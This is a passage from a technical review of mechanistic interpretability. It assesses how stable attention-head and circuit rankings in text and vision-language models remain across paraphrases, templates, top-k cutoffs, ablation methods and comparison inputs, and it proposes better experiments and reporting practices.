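Méloux and colleagues also found fairly stable results under paraphrase, though they studied connections between components instead of heads. They reworded the prompts for the recipient and later-year tasks but not for verb agreement, because those prompts were so simple. The average Jaccard index between circuits from paraphrased prompts was 0.799, compared with 0.561 for bootstrap resamples and 0.790 for newly generated datasets.

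The last two averages include verb agreement, so they aren't directly comparable with the first. The table shows only the five cases that all three tests cover.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
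| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap circuits were unusually poor, as the previous section explained, which is probably why rewording the prompts seemed to change a circuit less than redrawing prompts with the same wording. The new datasets are the better comparison. Compared with them, paraphrasing adds no visible instability on the recipient task. On the later-year task, the two Llama models give opposite results, and five cases are too few to conclude more.

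### Templates that use different connections

Wu and colleagues got a very different result on verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. They used 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. One pattern produces prompts like "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should be plural. Another produces prompts like "The teachers the parent", where the next verb should be singular, as in "The teachers the parent knows".

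They took 1,000 prompts from these templates and searched for a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. They made the circuits large enough that their effect on the output differed from the full model's by less than 20% on average. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Ranking all the connections by score, without choosing a cutoff, also produced two separate clusters.

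One possible explanation is the position of the noun that determines the verb. In the prompt about senators, that noun comes near the beginning, so heads have to carry its number to the last position. In the prompt about the parent, it is the last word, so the information is already there. If so, the two groups pose different problems and need different routes, even though both follow the same grammatical rule. None of the nine prompts in the VLM experiment changes the route in this way.

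Wu and colleagues also tested whether a circuit found on one of these two prompts would work on the other. They scored this as the probability of the correct verb form minus the probability of the incorrect one. The circuits have 712 and 754 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share about 164.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
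| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as a reversal, in which the borrowed circuit pushes the model toward the wrong verb, but there is a simpler explanation. In this test, every connection outside the circuit keeps its value from the comparison input, "The teachers the parents", which requires the opposite verb form. A circuit that carried nothing useful would therefore leave the model favoring that opposite form, which should also give a negative score. Without the score for such a circuit as a baseline, the score of −0.22 is evidence that the transfer failed, but not that the circuit pushed the model toward the wrong verb. Transfer in the other direction was fairly successful, retaining 73% of the full model's score despite the low overlap. Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different connections could do the same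 job, so low overlap alone does not prove that two templates use different mechanisms.

The separation is also less extreme in other settings. Wu and colleagues tested small models trained on code on two tasks, closing a string with the matching type of quotation mark and continuing correctly after the Python keywords "else" and "elif". Circuits for different templates had average Jaccard indices of about 0.21 to 0.45, so they shared roughly 35 to 62% of their connections, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

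Some of these models had undergone sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero. This makes circuits smaller, but it did not make the models use one circuit for every template. In the ordinary and sparse models with the most similar overall performance, the index was 0.37 and 0.31 respectively on the quotation task, and 0.39 in both on the keyword task. Making the models sparser increased the overlap between templates, but on the quotation task the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. The sparser models may have reused the same connections for everything because they had fewer available.

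Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They write that Franco, Tassis and colleagues observed the same dependence on templates in 2026 with a different search method, and proposed searching for a circuit for each template instead of each task.

Wu and colleagues instead see the dependence on templates as a shortcoming of current models and of how researchers define tasks. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. That definition might help researchers predict where an intervention will work, but it is less useful for an audit because every task then has a single circuit by definition. An auditor who asks whether a model reads colors from pictures wants to know whether it does so however people phrase the question.

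### A different question about the same image

Kadir and Sonntag tested Qwen3-VL-8B with different questions rather than rewordings of the same question. They showed the model strips of six pictures and either asked "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" or gave a prompt such as "Find the truck." They ranked the heads by their attention to the panel the prompt referred to. They also varied the picture collection (comics or photographs) and the tokens whose attention they measured (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer).

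The top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. The median overlap was 84 when the picture collection changed, 55 when the question changed, and 49 when the measured tokens changed. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about 9 in this model. The medians for question and token changes combine very different cases, which the table separates.

| What changes | Heads shared, of 100 |
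|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the data) | 96–99 |
| Picture collection | 78–91 |
| Question, with attention measured at the question's words | 73 and 79 |
| Question, with attention measured at the last token | 35 and 37 |
| Measured tokens, from the last token to the question or answer | 36–51 |
| Measured tokens, from the question to the answer | 70 and 79 |

Rankings that differ only in the question never come close to the median of 55. Changing the question changes the rankings moderately at the question's own words and greatly at the last token. This would make sense if the model uses the question's words to work out which panel to look at, which both questions require, and the last token to prepare the answer, which differs between them. At the last token, the top-20 list for photographs included 19 of the 20 heads originally found with comics when the "N-th panel" question was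 used, but only 5 when the "Find" question was used with the same photographs.

The effect probably varies between models. In seven other models, Kadir and Sonntag changed the question and the measured tokens at once, and the top-100 lists had 25 to 86 heads in common. The high end of that range is hard to interpret because a randomly drawn set shared up to 76 heads with one of the lists.

These results show that a list of "visual heads" depends on the question and on where the researcher measures attention, so any report of such a list should state both. They do not show how much a causal ranking would change. It might change less than these lists did. The sets chosen at the last token mattered no more to the answer than random heads did, so the large turnover there may be among heads that have little effect. A causal ranking might also change more, because a head can keep attending to the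 same place while it picks up different information, as the PaliGemma heads in the strawberry study did when the question changed from "here" to "usually".

"Find the truck" is also not a paraphrase of "What is happening in the third panel?", so the low overlap doesn't contradict the stable scores that Kim and colleagues found. If heads specialize, we would expect them to change between two different questions.

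### What an average over templates hides

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. But in the published averages, paraphrasing gave the highest overlap of the three tests. Both studies could still be right, because an average over several templates can be stable even if results differ between templates.

If a share w_t of the prompts uses template t, and head h has a mean effect of μ_{h,t} on that template, the head's overall mean is

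μ_h = Σ_t (w_t · μ_{h,t})

Here is an invented example with two templates, each supplying half of the prompts:

| Head | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The two most important heads are 1 and 2 for template A, and 3 and 4 for template B. Averaging over both templates gives heads 5 and 1, which is not the top pair for either. With enough prompts, the average would give heads 5 and 1 every time, so the result would look perfectly stable in a bootstrap. Paraphrasing every prompt would not reveal the problem either, as long as the reworded prompts kept the same balance of sentence patterns. But if template A supplied 80% of the prompts, the top two would be heads 1 and 2.

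Ordinary measures of uncertainty leave out this variation because they are calculated as if the chosen templates were the only ones. Suppose a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across all the templates people might use. A study with four randomly chosen templates would estimate the overall mean with a standard error of at least 0.1 (0.2/√4), even with a million prompts from each. Lowering that minimum would require more templates.

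Averaging could explain why the two text-only studies differ. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, and they note that studies like the one by Méloux and colleagues usually average over prompts from several templates. But the studies also used different tasks for their main results. Comparing them on the recipient task is difficult because the single-prompt circuits for that task in GPT-2 small did not meet the 20% error limit even with 6,000 connections, nearly a fifth of the total. We can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from averaging and how much from verb agreement being an unusual task.

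Kim and colleagues scored each wording separately, so averaging over wordings cannot explain the stability in the VLM. Their result is good evidence that simple paraphrases leave the image-reading heads largely unchanged in one model, but it does not cover the kind of change that split the circuits in GPT-2 small.

### An experiment that would decide it

An experiment on VLMs would have to vary paraphrases, templates and questions separately while keeping the pictures the same. It could use pictures of objects in unusual colors and ask for the color through six templates:

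- an open question after the image
- the same question before the image
- an unfinished sentence
- lettered options
- a yes-or-no question
- a request for a one-word label

Placing the question before the image is a particularly useful test. Tokens can attend only to what comes before them, so this is the only template in which the image tokens can attend to the question.

Four paraphrases of each template would give 24 wordings. Exact patching of all 784 heads of Qwen-VL 7B on 100 pictures with each wording would take about 1.9 million patched runs, roughly six times as many as the strawberry study. The comparison input should show the same object in another color and keep the wording unchanged. Lietzow and colleagues instead used a different question as the comparison input, so rewording their prompts would change both sides of the comparison. The test should also use only pictures for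 which the model answers correctly under all 24 wordings, so that the sample of pictures doesn't change with the wording.

Each template needs its own ranking, and the overlap between templates needs a realistic upper limit. Kadir and Sonntag set a good example by comparing rankings from halves of the data, both within a setting and between settings, so that sampling noise affected both comparisons equally. A second question about the same pictures, such as what the object is, would provide a lower reference point. If two color templates share no more heads than a color template and an object-naming template do, the ranking is not specific to color.

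The researchers should then ablate the heads selected with one template while prompting with another, and compare the drop in performance with the drops from ablating the second template's own heads and matched random heads. If the two lists of heads overlap heavily and cause equal drops, that would mean the heads are tied to the task rather than the wording. If the lists overlap little and the first template's heads do no more damage than random ones, the heads are specific to the template, and an evaluator would need a separate list for each template. If the lists overlap little but cause equal drops, that would mean different sets of heads can disrupt the same ability, perhaps because they capture different parts of one larger mechanism.

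The WHOOPS! test by Lietzow and colleagues partly addresses this question. It found most of the promoting heads again with new pictures and questions about more than color, which suggests that the same heads can come out even when the changes go beyond a paraphrase. But the questions kept the same basic contrast, so the test doesn't show whether the same heads would come out if the prompt used lettered options or an unfinished sentence.

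## How much depends on where the top-k cutoff is drawn?

The cutoff makes little difference to the strongest heads, but it determines which borderline heads count as important. It can also change how similar two rankings appear. Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention, once using comics and once using photographs. Both rankings had the same head in first place, but the overlap fell to about a third for lists of three to eight heads, then settled at 80 to 85% for lists of 40 or more.

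### How small errors change a list

Because a head is either on the top-k list or off it, a small error in its score can change the list. Suppose two heads are candidates for the last place, with true mean effects of 0.050 and 0.048, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 across examples. If the errors are independent, the weaker head takes the last place about 32% of the time with 100 examples and about 7% of the time with 1,000. Even with 100 examples, the scores are quite accurate, typically within 0.003 of their true values.

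Researchers usually score all heads on the same pictures, so the errors are rarely independent. If ρ is the correlation between the two heads' effects across pictures, the measured difference between them has a standard error of

SE = 0.03 · √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between the heads' effects | Wrong order, 100 examples | Wrong order, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% | less than 0.1% |
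| 0 | 32% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 35% | 11% |

A positive correlation between the two heads' scores makes the difference between them more stable, because an unusual sample of pictures shifts both scores in the same direction. The scores correlate positively if some pictures are easy to influence through any head, but the correlation could be negative if each head carries the color on pictures where the other does not. An evaluator should therefore calculate the difference between the heads picture by picture, because separate error bars for each head do not account for this correlation.

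The number of heads that change depends on how close together the scores are at the cutoff. If neighboring scores are d apart and each has an independent error of size s, the lists from two samples differ by roughly 0.56 · s/d heads. With s = 0.003, that is about one head when the scores are 0.002 apart and eight or nine when they are 0.0002 apart. Scores usually fall steeply at first and then flatten out, so the cutoff for a longer list tends to be where scores are closer together.

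### Four selection rules

| Rule | Example | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The 100 highest scorers | Always the same |
| Quota per layer | The top 3 heads in every layer | Always the same for a given model |
| Threshold in standard deviations | Heads more than 2 from the center | Depends on how the scores are distributed |
| Target effect | The fewest heads that produce 80% of the effect | Depends on how many heads share the work |

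The simplest cutoff is a fixed number. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) used attribution patching to rank activations involved in singular and plural agreement, then patched the top k. This rule makes lists easy to compare, but it returns k items even if only three of them matter. The same k is also a different share of the heads in each model, since twenty heads are 10% of those in PaliGemma 3B and 2% of those in LLaVA-NeXT.

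A quota per layer prevents a few layers from dominating the list, but it can exclude strong heads from those layers and include weak ones from elsewhere. Kadir and Sonntag compared the 100 highest-ranked heads overall with the top three from each of the model's 36 layers. They blocked each set from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, minus any fall when the image was unrelated to the question. For heads found with prompts like "Find the truck", measured at the words of the prompt, this necessity score was 12.6 percentage points with the overall top 100 and 4.6 with the quota. For heads found with the "N-th panel" question, the scores were similar, at 3.6 and 3.1. A quota also creates 36 cutoffs, each of which can fall between two heads with nearly equal scores.

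Lietzow and colleagues selected heads using a threshold of two standard deviations, so the number of heads can vary between models. However, they calculated the standard deviation from the same scores they applied the threshold to. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, 4.6% of the heads would be more than two standard deviations from the center. They selected between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads and present this as evidence that a sparse set of heads drives the decision. The threshold would select a small share of heads from almost any set of scores, so the evidence that these heads matter has to come from the ablations.

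When Lietzow and colleagues left out some of the pictures, only heads between 1.9 and 2.4 standard deviations from the center joined or left the promoting set. Raising the threshold to 2.4 would not remove this instability, because heads near 2.4 would then be borderline. A threshold gives a stable set only if few heads lie near it. The researchers kept the threshold at 2 throughout, so their test does not show whether a threshold of 1.5 or 2.5 would have changed the ablation results.

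The cutoff can be set by a target effect, so that the length of the list depends on what the heads do. Kim and colleagues, for example, counted the heads needed to reach set levels of faithfulness and completeness. Lietzow and colleagues applied a similar rule to layers, looking for the shortest run of consecutive layers that accounts for at least 80% of the total rise in the restoration score. In Qwen-VL 3B, this gave layers 21 to 28 with the recolored objects and 22 to 28 with the WHOOPS! pictures, so the two runs differ only by layer 21. The rule is less informative for LLaVA-NeXT, where the score levels off in the middle layers and jumps near the end. On WHOOPS!, its run extends from 35 to 94% of the way through the network, probably because a consecutive run has to include the middle layers, which add little.

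### Longer lists, different conclusions

The length of the list can determine whether two methods seem to find the same heads. The Gaze Heads and visual retrieval heads methods both rank heads by attention, but they use different prompts and measure attention at different tokens. Kadir and Sonntag found that the two methods' top-20 lists share only 2 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. In seven other models, the top-100 lists share 25 to 86 heads.

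But the figures differ in both k and model, so they do not isolate the effect of the cutoff. A comparison within Qwen3-VL-8B comes closer. For comics, with the same two combinations of prompt and token, the top-100 lists share 38 heads. With Kuncheva's correction for chance, agreement rises from 0.08 for the top 20 to 0.32 for the top 100. A researcher would therefore conclude that the methods find almost entirely different heads if the cutoff were 20, but moderately overlapping sets if it were 100.

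The overlaps in the other models may be high partly because those models have few heads. The largest overlap between a random set of 100 heads and a list was 78, which is what chance would produce in a model with about 128 heads (100²/78). Any two lists of 100 from such a model would share at least 72 heads, so if the figure of 86 comes from that model, it is weak evidence that the methods agree.

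The cutoff also affects how necessary the heads appear. Kadir and Sonntag measured the necessity score for sets of different sizes, all found with the "Find" prompt and attention from its own words:

| Heads blocked | Ranked on comics | Ranked on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 40 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| 140 | 20.4 | 9.2 |
| 160 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

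Every set scored higher than all the random sets from the same layers. But the 95% confidence interval for the top 20 from photographs runs from −1.1 to 4.1 points, so testing that set alone would leave it unclear whether blocking the heads has any effect. For the top 100, the interval is 8.6 to 16.5 points.

In both columns, most of the effect at 100 heads appears only after the 60th. The lower-ranked heads may matter more than the higher-ranked ones, since the ranking is based on attention rather than causal effects. They may also be backups, whose loss matters only once the other heads are gone. Or the combined damage may have to be large before it shows, because the model starts with a 99.5% probability of the right answer. The score also falls at some steps, such as when the photograph list grows from 100 to 140 heads. Some of these changes may be noise, since the intervals are about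 four points on either side.

This makes it hard to tell whether the heads that move in and out of a list matter. The comics and photograph lists share 85 of their top 100 heads, and blocking the 15 heads found only in one list had no detectable effect. In three similar comparisons, Kadir and Sonntag also blocked random groups of 9 to 29 of the shared heads, and this had no detectable effect either. Since blocking so few heads has no detectable effect even when both rankings include them, the result doesn't show that the disputed heads are unimportant.

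### Text heads and image heads

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) tested whether a VLM uses the same heads to find evidence in text and in images. Its aim was to identify the passages and pictures in a long document that support an answer. It scored the 1,536 heads of Qwen3-VL-30B using 90 questions with known supporting evidence, and concluded that the heads are largely shared overall but specialized at the top ranks.

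To score each head, the procedure replaces the supporting passage or picture with material of the same size from another document, then records how much less attention the head gives to that place. The paper calls this causal mediation analysis, but the procedure never alters a head or measures the effect on the answer. A high score therefore shows that changing the evidence changes the head's attention, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that head.

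The paper reports the overlap between the text and image lists as a Jaccard index, which converts into the following numbers of shared heads:

| Score | Shared heads, top 4 | Shared heads, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention when the evidence is replaced | 1 | 11 |
| Share of attention given to the evidence | 2 | 7 |

With the first score, 11 of the top 20 heads are shared, while two random lists would share fewer than one on average. This is good evidence that many heads respond to both kinds of evidence. The specialization among the top four heads is less certain, because one more shared head would raise the Jaccard index from 0.14 to 0.33. With the second score, the top four instead overlap proportionally more than the top 20.

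The paper also cites rank correlations, which are negative for the top four heads under both scores (−0.107 and −0.657). But it calculates them only for heads in at least one of the two lists, which lowers the correlation. Two lists with no heads in common would give a correlation of about −0.75 even if the full text and image rankings were unrelated.

A top-k cutoff would be most fragile among the low scores, where most heads fall. When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, about 80% of heads (roughly 1,230) score below 0.1, and fewer than 2% (at most 30) score above 0.6. Errors of the same size would therefore move far more heads across a cutoff below 0.1 than across one above 0.6.

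### Leaving borderline cases undecided

The method introduced in *Certified Circuits* does not force a decision about every component. It has three steps:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example at random with probability p.
2. Run the same selection procedure on each of them.
3. Keep a component if the procedure selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, reject it if the procedure omits it in more than τ of them, and otherwise abstain.

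The main image experiments used 50 images per class, 1,000 runs, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Each run therefore included about 20 images, and a component had to appear in more than 95% of the runs, with a margin for sampling error.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about small changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. A run deletes all the affected examples with probability pʳ, in which case the change cannot influence that run. The change can therefore lower a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ will stay above one half as long as

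r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p)

With the image settings, the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed image out of 50. The paper's theorem states, with 99.9% confidence, that the method's decision about a component will not change, but the proof shows only that most runs will still agree with that decision. A component selected in just over 95% of runs could drop to 55% after one change, making the method abstain. The guarantee therefore rules out a switch from "in" to "out", but components with selection rates near 95% are now the borderline cases, because one changed image can alter whether they are on the certified list.

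The random deletions add little instability, since the average Jaccard index between seeds was 0.973. When the researchers repeated the search on other image collections, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, except on ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely for both.

However, the method leaves many components undecided. With 50 images per class, protection against more than about three changes raised the abstention rate toward 50 to 75%, and the circuits became much less accurate. With 500 images, the rate stayed below 30% for up to 11 changes. Stronger guarantees require more deletions and therefore more data. In the text experiments, a guarantee against 59 changes required deleting 99% of the 100 prompts, which left an average of one per run.

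The certified circuits also identified their own class more accurately than the full model (95% versus 78% on ImageNet). But the test used only images assigned to that class, so a circuit that always chose it would score 100%. On ImageNet-O, whose images show objects from none of the model's classes, the certified circuits still chose the assigned class 98% of the time. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they recognize the right objects.

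The researchers tested neurons and connections in image classifiers and GPT-2 small but, as they note, not multimodal models. Applying the method to a VLM's heads should take little compute if a study has stored each head's score for each picture, because the runs can reuse those scores. In the image experiments, similar reuse made 1,000 runs take only 2.4 times as long as a single search. With the settings above, the guarantee would cover only one changed picture among the 73 usable ones for Qwen-VL 3B. An evaluator would probably find each head's selection rate more useful than the guarantee.

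### When a list is worth reporting

A top-k list is informative when the scores drop sharply at the cutoff. In PaliGemma 3B, Lietzow and colleagues found that ablating the most effective head flipped 58.7% of remembered colors, while ablating the next flipped 36.4%. With 121 pictures, sampling error is very unlikely to reverse that order, so naming the top head is reasonable. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating the top head flipped 9.4% of answers and ablating the second flipped 7.1%, a difference of about five pictures out of 212. If those were the true rates and the errors were independent, the order would reverse in about one sample in five, so a claim about which head comes first would be unreliable.

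An experiment that intervenes on a group of heads also needs a list of which ones to include. For such an experiment, the evaluator should publish how often each head is selected across resamples and repeat the intervention with shorter and longer lists. If the conclusion holds for 10, 20 and 40 heads, the exact cutoff matters little.

If the scores decline smoothly, reporting the full results is better than choosing a single cutoff. They should show every head's score in order, with its uncertainty, and the effect of ablating the top k heads as k increases. Readers can then see whether a few heads account for most of the effect or it builds up gradually, and they can apply their own cutoff. The ablations add little computation. For Qwen-VL 7B, testing 20 values of k on all 212 pictures would take 4,240 runs, about 1% of the number needed to score the heads by patching.

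## How much depends on the choice of intervention and of comparison input?

Head scores depend heavily on both choices, because a head's score is the difference between a normal run and an altered one. Two researchers who alter the run in different ways can rank the same heads differently without either making a mistake. In text-only models, changing the intervention or the comparison input can change most of the circuit that researchers identify. There is less evidence on heads in vision-language models, but in one study the heads selected by changing the picture had largely different functions from those selected by changing the question.

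### Replacement values

Here are two invented heads that affect whether the model answers "red" or "blue". The first three columns of numbers show what each head adds to the lead of "red" over "blue", and the last three show how that lead changes when a researcher replaces the head's output.

| Head | This picture | Average over pictures | Comparison picture | Effect with zero | Effect with average | Effect with comparison value |
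|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Head A ranks first when the replacement value is zero, and head B ranks first with either of the other values. Most of what A adds is a constant 3 that doesn't depend on the picture. Replacing A's output with zero removes both this constant and the part that varies, while replacing it with the average removes only the varying part. An evaluator who wants to know whether a head carries the strawberry's color should therefore be wary of a high score that appears only with zero.

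All three replacements can also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Zero removes the constant contribution that later layers normally receive from A. An average may match no real output. If a head writes one vector for red objects and another for blue ones, the average lies between them and represents neither color. A value from another input is a real output, but its combination with the other heads' outputs is new, since one head may now signal a goat while the others signal a puppy.

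The risk grows with the amount removed. Liu and colleagues, who study why VLMs report objects that aren't in the picture, set between 11 and 29 attention or MLP sublayers to zero, and accuracy fell to chance in all five models. They present this as evidence that these components support correct answers. But the components make up 14 to 38% of each model's sublayers, and removing any set that large might break a model. Their random control used milder scaling instead of zeroing, so it can't rule this out.

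A good way to check whether an intervention does specific damage is to test the model on other tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and a text that disagreed, with an instruction to follow one of them. Setting 40 selected heads to zero at the instruction's tokens reduced correct text-following by about 60 percentage points, while zeroing 40 random heads had little effect. The damage was fairly specific, because with 30 selected heads at zero, accuracy on questions about text in images was 63.3%, compared with 63.1% before, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.3% to 66.9%.

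*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) uses a less common replacement, the average output of the other heads in the same layer, to preserve the layer's overall structure. This is harder to justify than an average over inputs because each head has its own output matrix, so a vector that is meaningful coming from one head may be arbitrary coming from another. If the outputs of the other 31 heads in a LLaVA layer point in unrelated directions, their average is less than a fifth as long as a typical output (1/√31), which makes the method similar to zero ablation.

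Head scores can also depend on the token at which the researcher intervenes. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B at two positions. When they patched at the word in the question that names the correct answer, the largest average change in the logit difference was 0.016, and no head was important across all their datasets. When they patched at the tokens that open the model's turn, the change reached about 0.4, and several heads were consistently important.

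### Noise on image tokens

The crudest comparison input for a VLM is an image with heavy noise added. Liu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every image token, with a standard deviation three times that of the token values. The noisy values therefore have about 3.2 times the original standard deviation (√(1 + 3²)) and a correlation of about 0.32 with the originals.

This kind of noise removes everything at once, including the object, the background and the layout. A component can therefore score high by carrying any image information that affects the answer, even if that information isn't about the object. The study also patched whole sublayers, so its results can't be used to rank single heads.

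Liu and colleagues found 26 to 48 important components in each model and divided them into two groups. "Grounding" components have larger effects when the model answers correctly, and "hallucination" components have larger effects when it reports an object that isn't in the picture. The average effect of restoring a grounding component was positive on correct answers (0.13 to 1.59) and negative on wrong ones (−0.07 to −1.08). They infer that when a model hallucinates, the components that normally represent the picture represent the model's expectations instead.

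The reversal may have a simpler explanation in the choice of comparison input. Restoring part of the normal run moves the noisy run toward the model's normal answer, and if that answer is wrong, the effect counts as negative. The reversal would therefore appear even if these components only passed along the answer the model was already likely to give. The definition of the groups also favors a difference in this direction.

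Researchers can still use noise to find components that matter. When Liu and colleagues scaled down the hallucination components, false reports of objects fell by 40 to 76% on new questions, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Scaling down random components produced no such reduction. The smallest improvement was in LLaVA, where the rate fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of at most eight of the 400 test questions.

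### Matched pairs of pictures

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already argued, in work on text-only models, that noisy word vectors fall outside the range a model normally handles and can produce illusory results. They recommended swapping a word for a similar one instead. Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the same idea to images by pairing pictures that differ in one property, such as the puppy and the goat on grass.

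One study intervened on whole sublayers in LLaVA and in BLIP, an older VLM, and compared two kinds of altered input: images in which the animal was changed, and images with added noise. Changing the animal highlighted the MLPs in the middle layers, while noise highlighted only those in the last layers. The study argues that changing the animal is more reliable, partly because earlier studies also found the middle layers important, and partly because pictures altered by an image generator gave similar results. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because noise removes more information than changing the animal does and so could correctly highlight different layers.

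The study scored single heads with pairs but not with noise, so it doesn't show how noise would change a ranking of heads. It does compare changing the picture with changing the words, which meant replacing both answer options in the question with unrelated ones. A head counted as universal if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average in all three datasets, which covered objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions.

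In LLaVA, 12 heads met this standard only when the picture changed, 2 only when the words changed, and 7 in both cases. (The paper's text and table disagree about which head in layer 28 is one of the seven.) The picture list has 19 heads and the word list has 9, with a Jaccard index of 0.33. Two random lists of these lengths would share 0.2 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but 12 of the 19 heads on the picture list don't meet the standard when the words change instead. BLIP had one head of each type.

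Golovanevsky and colleagues then inferred from attention maps that BLIP's shared head links words to the matching parts of the picture, while LLaVA's shared heads draw attention away from a few uninformative patches that normally attract a lot of it. The patching scores are evidence that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of their roles are only as reliable as attention maps.

### Edited pictures

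The two photographs in a matched pair often differ in more than the intended property, for instance in the background. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that image encoders are robust to such differences. Wang and colleagues prefer to edit a single region of an image. A language model first rewrites the question, for example from "Is the chair made of wood?" to "Is the chair made of metal?" One tool then outlines the chair, and another redraws only the outlined area. The researchers discarded about 10% of the edits after inspection and kept only pictures for which the model was right before the edit and wrong after it.

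The cosine similarity between the image encoder's overall output before and after each kind of change measured how much image information the output retained.

| Change to the picture | Color questions | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Weakest Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
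| Redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Local edits disturb the encoder least, though the weakest noise disturbs it only slightly more. The measure also reflects only the size of a change, not whether the edit altered the right property or whether the result resembles the model's usual inputs.

Wang and colleagues used the edited pictures to study layers and sublayers. They scored heads on the original pictures, replacing each head with the average of the others, so their head results don't test the editing method. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they list eight "positive" heads, whose removal makes correct answers less likely. Three matter for attributes such as color, three others for objects and another two for relations. They also list "negative" heads, whose removal makes the correct answer more likely where the model was wrong, and three of them appear for all three kinds of question.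 Head 11 in layer 0 is positive for objects and negative for relations, so the sign of a head's effect can depend on the kind of question, although the paper describes positive and negative heads as mutually exclusive.

Golovanevsky's and Wang's teams both studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet none of the 21 universal heads in the first study is among the eight positive heads in the second. Two random lists of the same lengths would share only 0.16 heads on average. The studies used different replacement values, but they also used different questions, token positions and selection rules, so the replacement value may not be the main cause. The second list isn't arbitrary, since removing the top ten positive heads for each kind of question lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 for ten random heads. But calling certain heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B "important" means little without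 describing how the researchers found them.

### Changing the picture instead of the question

Lietzow and colleagues make the most direct comparison on VLM heads. They first selected heads by keeping the image of a blue strawberry and changing the question. As a robustness check, they kept the question and swapped the blue strawberry for a red one. Changing the color should pick out heads that read the color, rather than heads that determine whether the model uses it.

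The new selection covered 1.6 to 5.8% of each model's heads, and 61% of these heads were also on the original lists. That is far above chance, because the original lists cover less than 5% of heads. If the two lists were equally long, a 61% overlap would give a Jaccard index of 0.44. When a fifth of the pictures were left out, the index for promoting heads stayed at or above 0.88, so some of the change probably comes from the new comparison. The 0.44 and 0.88 aren't fully comparable, because the 0.44 also reflects suppressing heads, which are less stable.

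The difference is sharper in the ablations. The table gives the share of answers that flipped when the researchers ablated each selection's promoting heads.

| Model | Question changed: "usually" | Question changed: "here" | Picture changed: "usually" | Picture changed: "here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
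| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The pattern reverses in the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, where heads selected by changing the question mainly support remembered colors and heads selected by changing the picture mainly support visible ones. Lietzow and colleagues emphasize that intervening on the second group never flips more than 40.6% of the answers about the picture, which fits their view that visual answers are more robust. This limit could also mean that many heads read the color and the selection found only some of them.

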